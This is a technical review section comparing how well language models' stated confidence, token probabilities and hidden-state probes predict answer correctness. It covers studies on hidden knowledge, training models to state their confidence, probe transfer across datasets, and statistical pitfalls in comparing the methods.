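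In reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the order can reverse, with stated confidence separating correct from incorrect answers better than token probability does. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured both scores on TriviaQA. Stated confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.825 for Qwen3-14B and 0.669 for Ministral-3-8B, compared with 0.636 and 0.569 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. A likely reason is that the answer already appears in the reasoning, so the model gives those tokens a probability close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

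### Probes against stated confidence

Probes outperform stated confidence more consistently. Xi and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions with correctness labels. They tested it on ten responses to each of 1,000 questions from four factual datasets. The probe had a higher ROC-AUC than stated confidence for both models on all four datasets. For Qwen3-14B, it scored 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions and 0.826 against 0.705 on Natural Questions. Its calibration error was also 5 to 38 times lower.

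Much of this lead seems to come from separating questions a model can answer from those it can't. When Xi and colleagues compared only responses to the same question, the probe's ROC-AUC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer appeared among the samples. Choosing the response with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote. The probe is good at predicting whether the model will get a question right, but much less useful for choosing among its answers.

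Other studies find gaps of a similar size. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe on the best layer had a ROC-AUC 0.09 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence on recall and logical reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that states a probability with each forecast. Its stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5, but forecasts given a probability of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. A probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Recalibrating the stated probabilities could also correct much of that error without access to hidden states, so the ROC-AUC results bear more directly on the claim.

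### Hidden knowledge as correctly ranked answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed their experiment around answers to the same question, which removes the problem of question difficulty. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method:

$$K(q) = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to } q}$$

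$K$ is the within-question ROC-AUC, except that ties count as 0 instead of 1/2. A model has "hidden knowledge" if a score from its internal computations gives a higher average $K$ than any score from its token probabilities.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The two correct and four incorrect candidate answers form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. For Gemma 2 9B, sequence probability scored the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five and a probe in all eight. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. Counting that tie as half a point would raise its $K$ from 0.625 to 0.688.

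The full study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a judging model marked them. They added the reference answer on the 64% of questions where the model hadn't produced it. The linear probe read the hidden state for the question and answer together. Its training data paired a correct greedy answer with an incorrect sampled answer to the same question, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning which questions were easy.

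The probe had a higher average $K$ than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average lead over the best output score was 40% in relative terms (a $K$ of 0.70 against 0.50 would be one example). The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output score, and it explains most of this difference in the lead, because Llama was much better at checking answers than at producing them.

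None of these output scores is stated confidence. Gekhman and colleagues tried asking for confidence as a number, on several scales, but dropped the method because it performed poorly. The gap would probably have been larger with stated confidence, but the 40% figure doesn't measure that comparison.

In the study, the probe sometimes identified correct answers that the models almost never gave. On 9% of questions, it ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the reference answer hadn't appeared in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which required that the model had produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. The models might still give such answers occasionally, since an answer with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from 1,000 samples about 37% of the time.

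A shortcut in the training data is unlikely to explain this. The correct training answers came from greedy decoding, which produces answers the model assigns high probability, and the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which produces less probable answers. A probe that had only learned to score probable answers higher would have ranked the missing answers low. It might still have learned what correct answers to these four kinds of question tend to look like. Testing a probe on another model's hidden states, with the same candidate answers, would help rule that out.

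The practical gain was small. Accuracy was 21.2% with greedy decoding, 22.3% when picking the most probable answer, and 23.7% when picking the answer with the highest probe score. The published table has no row for P(True), the strongest output score. Picking by probe score reached 32.0% when the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates whenever it was missing, but nobody could do that in practice.

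This is still the best evidence for the stronger claim. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can represent doubt about an answer without knowing the right one, but that ranking the right answer above every plausible alternative is closer to knowing it. Their probe may have done better within questions than Xi and colleagues' probe because they trained it on pairs of answers to the same question and applied it to the hidden state after the answer. The two studies also used different models, questions and candidate answers, so their results don't directly conflict.

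### Detecting a planted error

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested four small Qwen and Llama models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on arithmetic problems with several steps. The researchers trained a probe to recognise versions of the problems in which they had replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong number. The probe therefore detects something else, even though the paper's title suggests the same conclusion.

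The probe's ROC-AUC was above 0.98 for every model. It stayed above 0.91 for types of error missing from the probe's training data, such as a wrong unit or an answer ten times too large. The researchers then used the same probe, on altered problems only, to predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. Its ROC-AUC on this task was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing.

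The study doesn't show that an internal signal ranks a model's answers better than stated confidence, but it isn't strong evidence against that either. The researchers trained the probe to give every altered problem a high score, so the training didn't reward separating altered problems from one another. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right might have done better.

Stated confidence also did poorly. It clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the models were wrong about equally often at both ends. But having low confidence in the final answer isn't the same as saying that an earlier step is wrong. To test whether a model notices the planted error and can say so, researchers should ask it directly whether the earlier steps are correct.

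Even if a model represents the planted error, that representation may not cause its mistakes. In one experiment, researchers had the models redo the altered step. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of problems, down from 96% to 100%, but accuracy didn't improve by a similar amount.

### When hidden states do no better

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* counts against the idea that hidden states contain much information about correctness that the model does not express. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four options and recorded the hidden state just before the model chose one. The best linear probe predicted correctness with a ROC-AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the probability of the chosen option after calibration on separate questions.

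The 0.59 is partly due to the probe's limits. The model computes the option probabilities from the hidden state at that same token, so any information about correctness in those probabilities must also be in the hidden state. A linear probe evidently missed some of it. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the option probability did, so the result is compatible with the hidden state separating them slightly better than stated confidence does.

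The option probability and stated confidence had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. The same hidden states explained 58% of the variation in the option probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. They still explained a substantial share of each measure after controlling for the other, and neither measure added much to predictions of the other once the hidden state was known. The two measures therefore seem to draw on partly separate information at the same place in the model.

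Stated confidence also contained information that the option probability did not. When the researchers asked the questions again with an option to decline, all four models tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, were more likely to decline a question if they had stated low confidence in the first round. This held even after accounting for the option probability and the question's difficulty. Stated confidence may partly reflect how willing the model is to commit to an answer, as well as how likely the answer is to be right.

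To test for a causal effect, the researchers pushed Gemma's hidden states along a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Declining a question is a way of expressing doubt, so recording only stated numbers can miss some of what the model expresses.

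### What a fair comparison holds equal

Probes usually train on hundreds or thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while a model states its confidence without using such labels. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes trained on correctness labels separated correct from incorrect answers, but probes trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states did not. The information was available in both cases, but only the probes trained on correctness labels learned to use it.

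Giving stated confidence the same labels isn't straightforward, because recalibration uses labels but can't improve the ranking. As a better alternative, Xi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on stated confidence, response length, the number of hesitations and the token probabilities. The table shows the regression's ROC-AUC for Ministral-3-8B on two datasets that weren't used for training.

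| Score | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.643 | 0.531 |
| Stated confidence and surface features, with labels | 0.687 | 0.542 |
| Hidden-state probe, with labels | 0.805 | 0.615 |

On Natural Questions, the labelled surface features close about a quarter of the gap between stated confidence and the probe, so they don't fully explain the probe's lead. On SimpleQA the gap is smaller and the intervals are wide, because the model got only 6% of the questions right.

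In other studies, fitted output scores perform much closer to probes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Platt scaling brought the Brier score of the best output-based signal to 0.187, compared with 0.184 for a linear probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted whether a model would fall for misleading shortcuts in physics problems, rather than whether it would answer correctly. Its probe's ROC-AUC was 0.033 higher than a fitted entropy baseline's, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141 for the difference. The paper recommends comparing probes with fitted baselines on the same test items by default, because only this comparison shows whether access to the hidden states is worth having.

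Stated confidence is at a further disadvantage because the numbers are coarse. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and states 95% confidence on all but 50 answers, which get lower numbers and are all wrong. Its ROC-AUC is only 0.56, because most correct-incorrect pairs are ties. This limitation matters to someone who receives only the stated number. But to assess what the model could report, it would be fairer to average several stated numbers for each answer, or to weight each possible number by the probability the model gives it.

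Missing confidence values can also distort the comparison. Only 72% of Qwen3-14B's responses on Natural Questions included a usable confidence, while the probe could score all of them. Xi and colleagues calculated each method's ROC-AUC on the responses it could score, so the two figures in their main comparison cover partly different sets of responses. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead replaces missing values with the average stated confidence, and also tries several prompts to find a strong one.

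The choice of prompt matters because researchers routinely search over layers and token positions for the probe. But most benchmarks ask for confidence with a single wording, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). Sinhal and colleagues made MedGemma's nearly constant stated confidence more informative just by restructuring the prompt. Ferdous chose a prompt after trying three on five photographs, and acknowledges that this prompt may partly explain the nearly constant replies.

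A fair comparison would test the internal signal and the stated confidence on the same answers, including those for which the model gave no usable confidence number. Researchers would choose the confidence prompt on the same labelled data they use to choose the layer, and let the model state its confidence on a scale fine enough to avoid most ties. They would then report a confidence interval for the paired difference in AUC, on a dataset they had not used to develop either method. To support a claim about what a model knows of its own answers, they would also need to compare several answers to the same question.

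### Training a model to state better confidence

If stated confidence is poor because the model was never taught to report it well, more training might fix it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B, with a preregistered method and success criteria. Before this training, the model's stated confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.554 on trivia questions, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first answer token and 0.619 to 0.837 for probes, depending on the layer and token.

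The training data came from 2,000 other trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each and set a target confidence according to how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The registered method kept only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't train on wrong answers. But this removed nearly all the low targets. The model learned to state high confidence every time, and its ROC-AUC fell to 0.509, which met the registered criterion for stopping.

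In a later, unregistered experiment, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order reached only 0.501, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. The trained model stated only two confidence values, each on about half of the questions. It was right on 22.3% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77.1% of those where it stated 95%.

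Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7% without the filter and to 49.6% with it, so training on wrong answers doesn't seem to have caused the drop. Because the trained model gives different answers, its AUC of 0.774 can't be compared directly with the AUCs of the original model's probes. The result also comes from a single run on one model, and the gain on MMLU was smaller, from 0.535 to 0.616.

Cacioli describes the targets as the model's own self-consistency, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.999 on the test questions. But the targets count *correct* samples, which requires the answer key, so nobody could compute them for a new question. Ordinary self-consistency, which measures only whether the samples agree, would give high scores to errors the model repeats. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to state better confidence from correctness labels, but not that it can learn this by observing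 its own consistency.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that training a model's stated confidence only on correct responses narrowed the range of values it stated and weakened calibration. The best results came from training reasoning and answers on correct responses only, but confidence on both correct and incorrect ones.

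Xi and colleagues used a probe's scores to train a model to state its confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions, scored them with the probe and replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score. In one response, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British European City of Culture, when the correct answer is Glasgow, and gave a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 66, so 66 replaced 85 throughout the text. A judging model rejected responses whose wording did not fit the new number. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

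The table shows the ROC-AUC of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA and its average over three datasets that weren't used for training.

| Source of the confidence used in training | TriviaQA | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| The original stated confidence | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| Share of sampled answers that were correct | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe's score for each response | 0.928 | 0.783 |
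| Probe's average score for the question | 0.930 | 0.785 |
| Correctness of each answer (ConfTuner) | 0.913 | 0.815 |

Fine-tuning without changing the confidence values brought little or no improvement, so the gain comes from the new values. The trained model states its improved confidence in ordinary text, so users no longer need access to the hidden states. Accuracy didn't fall, unlike in Cacioli's experiment.

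The probe's score was a better training target than the share of correct samples, even though that share estimates more accurately how often the model gets a training question right. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn because it depends only on what the model already represents. The share of correct samples also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only learn that variation by memorising it for each question.

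But training a model to state higher confidence in correct answers than in incorrect ones doesn't require a probe. ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the final confidence directly on whether each answer was correct, had the highest ROC-AUC on the other datasets, though from a single run. However, in 28% of its responses that also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, the final confidence differed from it by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

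The model could have improved just by learning to report which questions it tends to get right, because giving every response to a question the same average score worked as well as scoring each response separately. All the successful methods also relied on correctness labels, directly or through the probe, and fine-tuning changed the model's weights. These results therefore don't show that the original model knew its answers were wrong and failed to say so.

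Errors that the model repeats remained a problem. Xi and colleagues also tested the method on MMLU, asking each question with the options in four different orders. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer every time, its average confidence was high both before and after training, and the probe's average score was still 0.67.

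## Why the ranking of methods changes between models and datasets

A method that does well on one model and dataset can fail on another. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests ten scores, none of which uses correctness labels, on five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The table shows the ROC-AUC of six of these scores, first for Qwen3-4B, then for Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. CoE-R compares how much the hidden state changes in size and in direction from layer to layer. Eigenscore, introduced in INSIDE, measures how spread out the hidden states of several sampled answers are.

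| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.74 / 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.33 / 0.87 / 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.63 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.84 / 0.69 / 0.82 |
| Stated confidence | 0.83 / 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.88 / 0.48 |
| Eigenscore | 0.74 / 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.82 / 0.59 |
| CoE-R | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.72 / 0.19 |
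| Semantic entropy | 0.50 / 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.61 / 0.53 |

On TriviaQA, stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers better than sequence probability does for Qwen, but worse for the other two models. On PopQA, sequence probability is among the best scores for Ministral, but it is inverted for Qwen, so incorrect answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

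### Proxy failure

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues call this "proxy failure". Each score measures something about the model's behaviour, such as how predictable its wording is, and stands in for correctness only as long as the two happen to go together. They prove a limit on how well a score can do when it carries little information about correctness. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the score and correctness, which is the most that knowing the score could reduce the log-loss of a prediction. With $p$ for the share of correct answers,

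$$\left|\text{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2p(1-p)}}.$$

If $I$ is 0.01 nats, the ROC-AUC can't exceed 0.64 when half of the answers are correct, or 0.74 when 90% are correct.

They also show that token entropy can carry almost no information about correctness. In their example, a model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer at one token and writes routine words everywhere else. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could then have the same entropy at every position. This proves that such a model is possible, but it doesn't establish how often real models behave this way.

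The bound doesn't explain the worst failures in the table. CoE-R's ROC-AUC of 0.19 for Gemma on PopQA is far from 0.5, so the score must carry a lot of information about correctness there, but the direction of the relation has reversed. A score can also be very informative and have a ROC-AUC of 0.5, for example if the correct answers all get middling scores and the wrong ones are split evenly between very high and very low scores.

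The proposed remedy, Truth Anchoring, trains a small neural network on labelled answers to turn one raw score into a probability of correctness. A mapping that keeps the scores in order can't change the ROC-AUC, and the ROC-AUC for Ministral's token-probability scores mostly stayed the same. The large gains come from cases where the raw score tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. CoE-R's ROC-AUC rose from 0.349 to 0.651 for Ministral on SciQ and from 0.185 to 0.815 for Gemma on PopQA. Both new values are 1 minus the old ones, so the network had learned to reverse the score.

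Anchoring requires labels from the right dataset. For Ministral, CoE-R is inverted on SciQ but works on PopQA, so a reversal learned on SciQ would lower ROC-AUC on PopQA. Across the ten scores, anchoring on SciQ lowered ROC-AUC on PopQA by an average of 0.06, while anchoring on TriviaQA raised it on SciQ by an average of 0.05. Very small training sets can also lower ROC-AUC. With eight labelled TriviaQA answers, the average fell by 0.07, though calibration still improved.

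### Misleading context

A false document in the prompt can stop a model's confidence from predicting whether its answer is correct. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, both of which come with supporting passages. They had a version of GPT-4.1 rewrite the passages to contain plausible but false information. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the true passage and 15 times with the false one.

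Most questions had nearly all their answers right when the model was given the true passage, and most had nearly all of them wrong when it was given the false one. On questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with the false one, the wrong answers had about as little uncertainty as the correct answers given without a passage.

In the paper's opening example, Qwen2.5-7B is asked to name the president of the United States. Without a passage, its most likely first token is "Joe", with a logit of 30.6 against 25.9 for the runner-up. With a passage saying that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, its most likely first token is "Ol", with a logit of 45.3 against 32.0. After the softmax, "Joe" has a probability of about 98% and "Ol" has a probability of practically 100%.

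The measure of uncertainty in the main experiment is less convincing than this example. For the $K$ most likely tokens, with logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$, it is

$$\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}.$$

Logits of 30 and 25 give a result of 0.035. Adding 10 to both logits lowers the result to 0.026 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a lower result doesn't necessarily mean the model is more sure of its choice. Zhou and colleagues also plot the average over each answer's least uncertain tokens, which may be routine words rather than the false name.

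If the effect is real, the share of false passages in a dataset can determine a method's ROC-AUC. Suppose 100 correct answers all have the same high confidence and 100 wrong answers all have low confidence, so the ROC-AUC is 1. With the same model and method, adding 100 wrong answers that have this high confidence because of a false passage lowers the ROC-AUC to 0.75. If all the wrong answers are of this kind, it is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues report that classifiers trained on hidden states detected unreliable answers better than the direct uncertainty measures did. Such a classifier could partly be detecting which kind of passage the prompt contained, as the one in InnerExpert may have done.

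### ProbeDrift

The ranking of trained probes also depends on where their training data came from. Published claims about this effect disagree, partly because the tests differ so much. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found no two papers that had tested transfer on the same combination of datasets. Their framework, ProbeDrift, trains every probe on 1,800 answers and tests it on the same six datasets. They used it to train over 2,000 probes, with training data that was progressively less like the test data.

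Reference answers are about two words long in three of the test datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) and average 37 words in the other three (PubMedQA and two sets of news summaries). AlignScore gives partial marks for correctness, so the researchers report the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead of ROC-AUC. A PRR of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, so 0.5 is a good result here. The table gives the average PRR on short answers for Llama 3.1 8B. The probes on hidden states use Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and "Uhead" is a small transformer that reads attention weights and token probabilities.

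| Training data | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer | Uhead | Sequence probability | Hybrid Back-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Nine other datasets, several tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Three summary datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
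| One summary dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Sequence probability needs no training, so its result is the same in every row. The middle-layer probe beat it by 0.06 with matching training data and trailed it by 0.11 to 0.31 otherwise. Only one method from earlier papers beat sequence probability on short answers after any shift. It combined sequence probability with a measure of how unusual the hidden states are, and it led by 0.02, on Llama only. On Gemma 2 9B, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.64, while the middle-layer probe reached 0.58 even with matching training data.

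The researchers ordered the rows by increasing shift, but the middle-layer probe did worst in the third row, not the last. In that row, the other question-answering dataset is MedQUAD, which covers medical questions. After training on it, the probe had a PRR of 0.46 on TriviaQA but only 0.03 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. Datasets for the same task aren't necessarily alike. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their levels mix several kinds of change, including answer length, topic and difficulty.

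On long answers, sequence probability is near chance for Llama (−0.01) and slightly below chance for Gemma (−0.10). The middle-layer probe reaches 0.32 for both models when trained on matching data, but only −0.05 to 0.12 when the test data differs from the training data. So a probe is useful on long answers if labelled answers from the same source are available; otherwise neither method is much use.

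### Choices that matter only after a shift

Some design choices, such as which layer to use, have little effect when the training and test data match but a much larger one when they come from different tasks. Averaged over six models, the middle layer had a PRR of 0.59 on matching data, and the last layer had 0.55. After training on a different task, the middle layer had 0.20 and the last layer 0.05. One of the six models, Qwen2.5-3B, did best with a later layer.

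Averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens helped in a similar way. Compared with using the last token alone, it raised the average PRR from 0.57 to 0.59 on matching data, and from 0.08 to 0.20 after training on a different task. Changing the type of probe mattered much less, although some ways of fitting a linear probe transferred worse. Using two or four times as much training data didn't reliably help.

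The training labels mattered most on long answers. Stacey and colleagues trained probes on PubMedQA with labels from either AlignScore or GPT-5 acting as a judge, then tested each probe against both sets of labels. The probe trained on GPT-5's labels had a PRR of 0.69 against GPT-5's labels and −0.08 against AlignScore's. When the probe was trained on summaries instead, the figures were 0.46 and 0.13. Whether a probe appears to transfer can therefore depend on which labels are used to test it.

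AlignScore and GPT-5 evidently measure different things on PubMedQA. Some of Llama's replies were just "yes" or "no", and these got low AlignScores. But Stacey and colleagues found that a probe needs to do more than separate these replies from the longer ones to perform well, so reply length can't be the whole explanation. In a small check on news summaries, GPT-5 agreed with a human reader somewhat better than AlignScore did, but with only 50 pairs of summaries and one reader, the intervals overlap widely.

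### Why a probe fails on new data

Stacey and colleagues conclude that probes fail on new data because the information about correctness takes a different form in the hidden states, rather than being absent. They reduced Llama's hidden states to two dimensions, chosen to predict correctness on the training data. Better and worse answers partly separated when the training data matched the test data, but largely overlapped when the training data came from another task. Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset still worked, which suggests that the hidden states contained information about correctness in every dataset.

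A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. On trivia, the correct answers have states (5, 1) and (4, 2), and the incorrect ones have (1, 2) and (2, 1). A difference-of-means probe trained on these answers has weights of (3, 0) and separates them perfectly. On summaries, the correct answers have states (1, 5) and (2, 4), and the incorrect ones have (2, 1) and (3, 2). The trivia probe gives the correct summaries scores of 3 and 6 and the incorrect ones 6 and 9, for a ROC-AUC of 0.125. A probe trained on the summaries has weights of (−1, 3) and a ROC-AUC of 1 on them.

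The evidence doesn't show what the probes learned. A probe trained on trivia may detect topics on which the model is often wrong, and those topics don't occur in news summaries. Errors might have the same internal sign in both datasets even if hard questions have different signs. Comparing answers to the same question before and after a shift would help separate these explanations.

### Falling back on sequence probability

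Hybrid Back-Off, the last column of the table, relies less on the probe the further an answer lies from the training data. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the training data varies little in that direction. Let $R$ be the share of training answers that lie closer to the centre than the new one. The weight on sequence probability is

$$w = \min(R + 0.5,\; 1),$$

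and the probe gets the rest. The method converts both scores to ranks before combining them. If an answer lies further out than 20% of the training answers, sequence probability has a weight of 0.7. Beyond the midpoint, the probe has no weight at all.

Even when the test answers are distributed like the training answers, the probe contributes little to the combination, because the average weight on sequence probability is 0.875. The combination still reached 0.66 on Llama's short answers, more than either of its parts. After a large shift, the combination uses only sequence probability, which explains the identical values in the last three rows.

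The method therefore shares the weaknesses of sequence probability. On matching data, it scored 0.20 for Llama's long answers, while the probe alone scored 0.32. It also needs a batch of answers to rank against one another, but a deployed system often has to judge answers one at a time.

### Compressed features and raw hidden states

In their comparison of 19 feature types, Srey and colleagues also tested how well probes transfer between datasets. They grouped their seven datasets into factual questions, yes/no questions and multiple choice, and tested each probe on the other datasets in its group and on the other two groups. Hidden states and attention features had done best when training and test data matched, but they lost much of their lead on other datasets. ROC-AUC fell less for Internal Variance, which uses three numbers per answer, and for the ten highest token probabilities. More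 flexible probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, perhaps because they fit more patterns specific to one dataset.

ProbeDrift seems to find the opposite: middle-layer hidden states were its most robust trained feature, while token probabilities and the Lookback Ratio did poorly on their own. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference. Srey and colleagues tested hidden states from the last layer, averaged over all layers, and concatenated across all layers, but not from the middle layer alone. ProbeDrift's last-layer probe also did badly after a shift, so Srey and colleagues may have compared their compressed features with a weaker baseline than middle-layer hidden states.

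The shifts also differ in size, since moving from trivia to multiple-choice science questions is a smaller change than moving from summaries to trivia. Compression alone doesn't make a feature robust, because one method in ProbeDrift reduces each layer to a single distance and still fell to a PRR of −0.15 after training on MedQUAD. A direct test would compare Internal Variance and a middle-layer probe on the same shifts.

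Across the studies, a probe's lead on matching data does not reliably predict its performance elsewhere, and simple measures of output probability are comparatively stable. Internal Variance includes token entropy, and in ProbeDrift, sequence probability was the most stable score on short answers.

Srey and colleagues also tested a much larger change of data, from short answers to long texts. They trained probes on short answers from all seven datasets, without any labels from the long texts. They then used the probes to check single claims in texts that three models had written about 500 subjects, including people, cities, films and inventions. For Qwen3-8B, probes on compressed features were among the best methods on average. For Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, scores that need no training were often as good or better. The ranking also changed between subject areas, and some probes were close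 to chance in some areas. The researchers recommend such probes as a starting point until labels are available. They ran the transfer experiments with a single random seed, so small differences in the ranking may not be stable.

### Twenty-five reasoning tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained the same kind of linear probe on 25 reasoning tasks, so their results show how much ROC-AUC varies when the method stays the same. The average was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a range from 0.71 to 0.92, and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B, with a range from 0.52 to 0.93.

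These figures measure how well a probe predicts whether a hidden state will lead the model to the right answer when inserted into another prompt, not how well it detects wrong answers. The researchers had the model reason step by step and saved its hidden states. They then asked the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the last hidden state of that prompt with one of the saved states. The saved state was labeled positive if the model then answered correctly. A chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can therefore contain positive states, and one that ends in the right answer can contain many negative ones. On average, only 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were labeled positive.

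The probe may partly detect that the model is about to write the answer, since a state from that moment would be likely to produce it in the other prompt too. It may also detect questions on which most states work, which would help its score because the ROC-AUC pools states from different questions. The researchers kept all the states from each question in the same part of the data, though, so the probe couldn't memorise questions.

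A task's ROC-AUC did not correlate significantly with the model's accuracy on it. On a multi-step arithmetic task, Llama answered only 0.4% of the questions correctly without reasoning, yet the probe's ROC-AUC was 0.88. But the strongest rank correlation was 0.31, and with 25 tasks it would have to be about 0.4 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relation.

Probes transferred better between tasks of the same type, such as two arithmetic tasks, than between tasks of different types. The average ROC-AUC was 0.71 versus 0.65 for Llama and 0.67 versus 0.62 for Qwen. Transfer was weakest between arithmetic and other tasks. This fits the pattern in ProbeDrift, though with a different kind of label.

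### Telling the causes apart

A change in ranking can reflect a real difference between models, a difference between datasets, or noise. Noise is the easiest to underestimate. Suppose one method's true AUC is 0.02 higher than another's, and the paired difference has a standard error of 0.02 on each dataset. The worse method will score higher on about one dataset in six. Over ten independent datasets, the chance that this happens at least once is 82%.

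A probe's score also depends on the random seed used in training. In the main ProbeDrift run, which used a single seed, a last-layer probe trained on summaries had a PRR of −0.33 on SciQ. Over five seeds, its average was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.35 in the main run and averaged 0.29 over five seeds. The middle layer did better in both cases, but its advantage was 0.68 with one seed and 0.31 with five.

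To show that a ranking really differs between two datasets, researchers have to test the change in the lead. Finding a significant lead on one dataset and none on the other isn't enough. If a probe leads by 0.06 on one dataset, with a standard error of 0.02, and by 0.01 on another, with a standard error of 0.03, then the lead has changed by 0.05 with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.036.$$

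That is 1.4 standard errors, so the two leads may well be the same.

Some reversals are too large to be explained by noise. Qwen3-4B's sequence probability had a ROC-AUC of 0.33 on PopQA. Even if the test set had only 200 answers, 40 of them correct, the standard error would be about 0.05, and the result would be more than three standard errors below chance.

Once noise is ruled out, testing several models on the same datasets helps show whether a change in ranking comes from the model or the dataset. P(True) was at chance on SciQ for all three models in the first table and clearly better on PopQA for all three, so its weakness depends on the dataset. In ProbeDrift, the gap between sequence probability and perplexity also depends on the dataset. For Llama, both had a PRR of 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.45 on CoQA, but on SciQ sequence probability had 0.58 and perplexity had 0.20. For Gemma, the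 two were also close on TriviaQA and CoQA but far apart on SciQ (0.61 and 0.18). Something about the SciQ answers favours sequence probability, which falls as answers get longer.

The next step is to change one property of the data at a time. Researchers can compare only answers of similar length, leave out refusals, remove the supporting documents, or have a second marker label the same answers. If the gap between two methods closes, the changed property was probably responsible. If it closes when researchers compare only answers to the same question, the cause was the mix of easy and hard questions.

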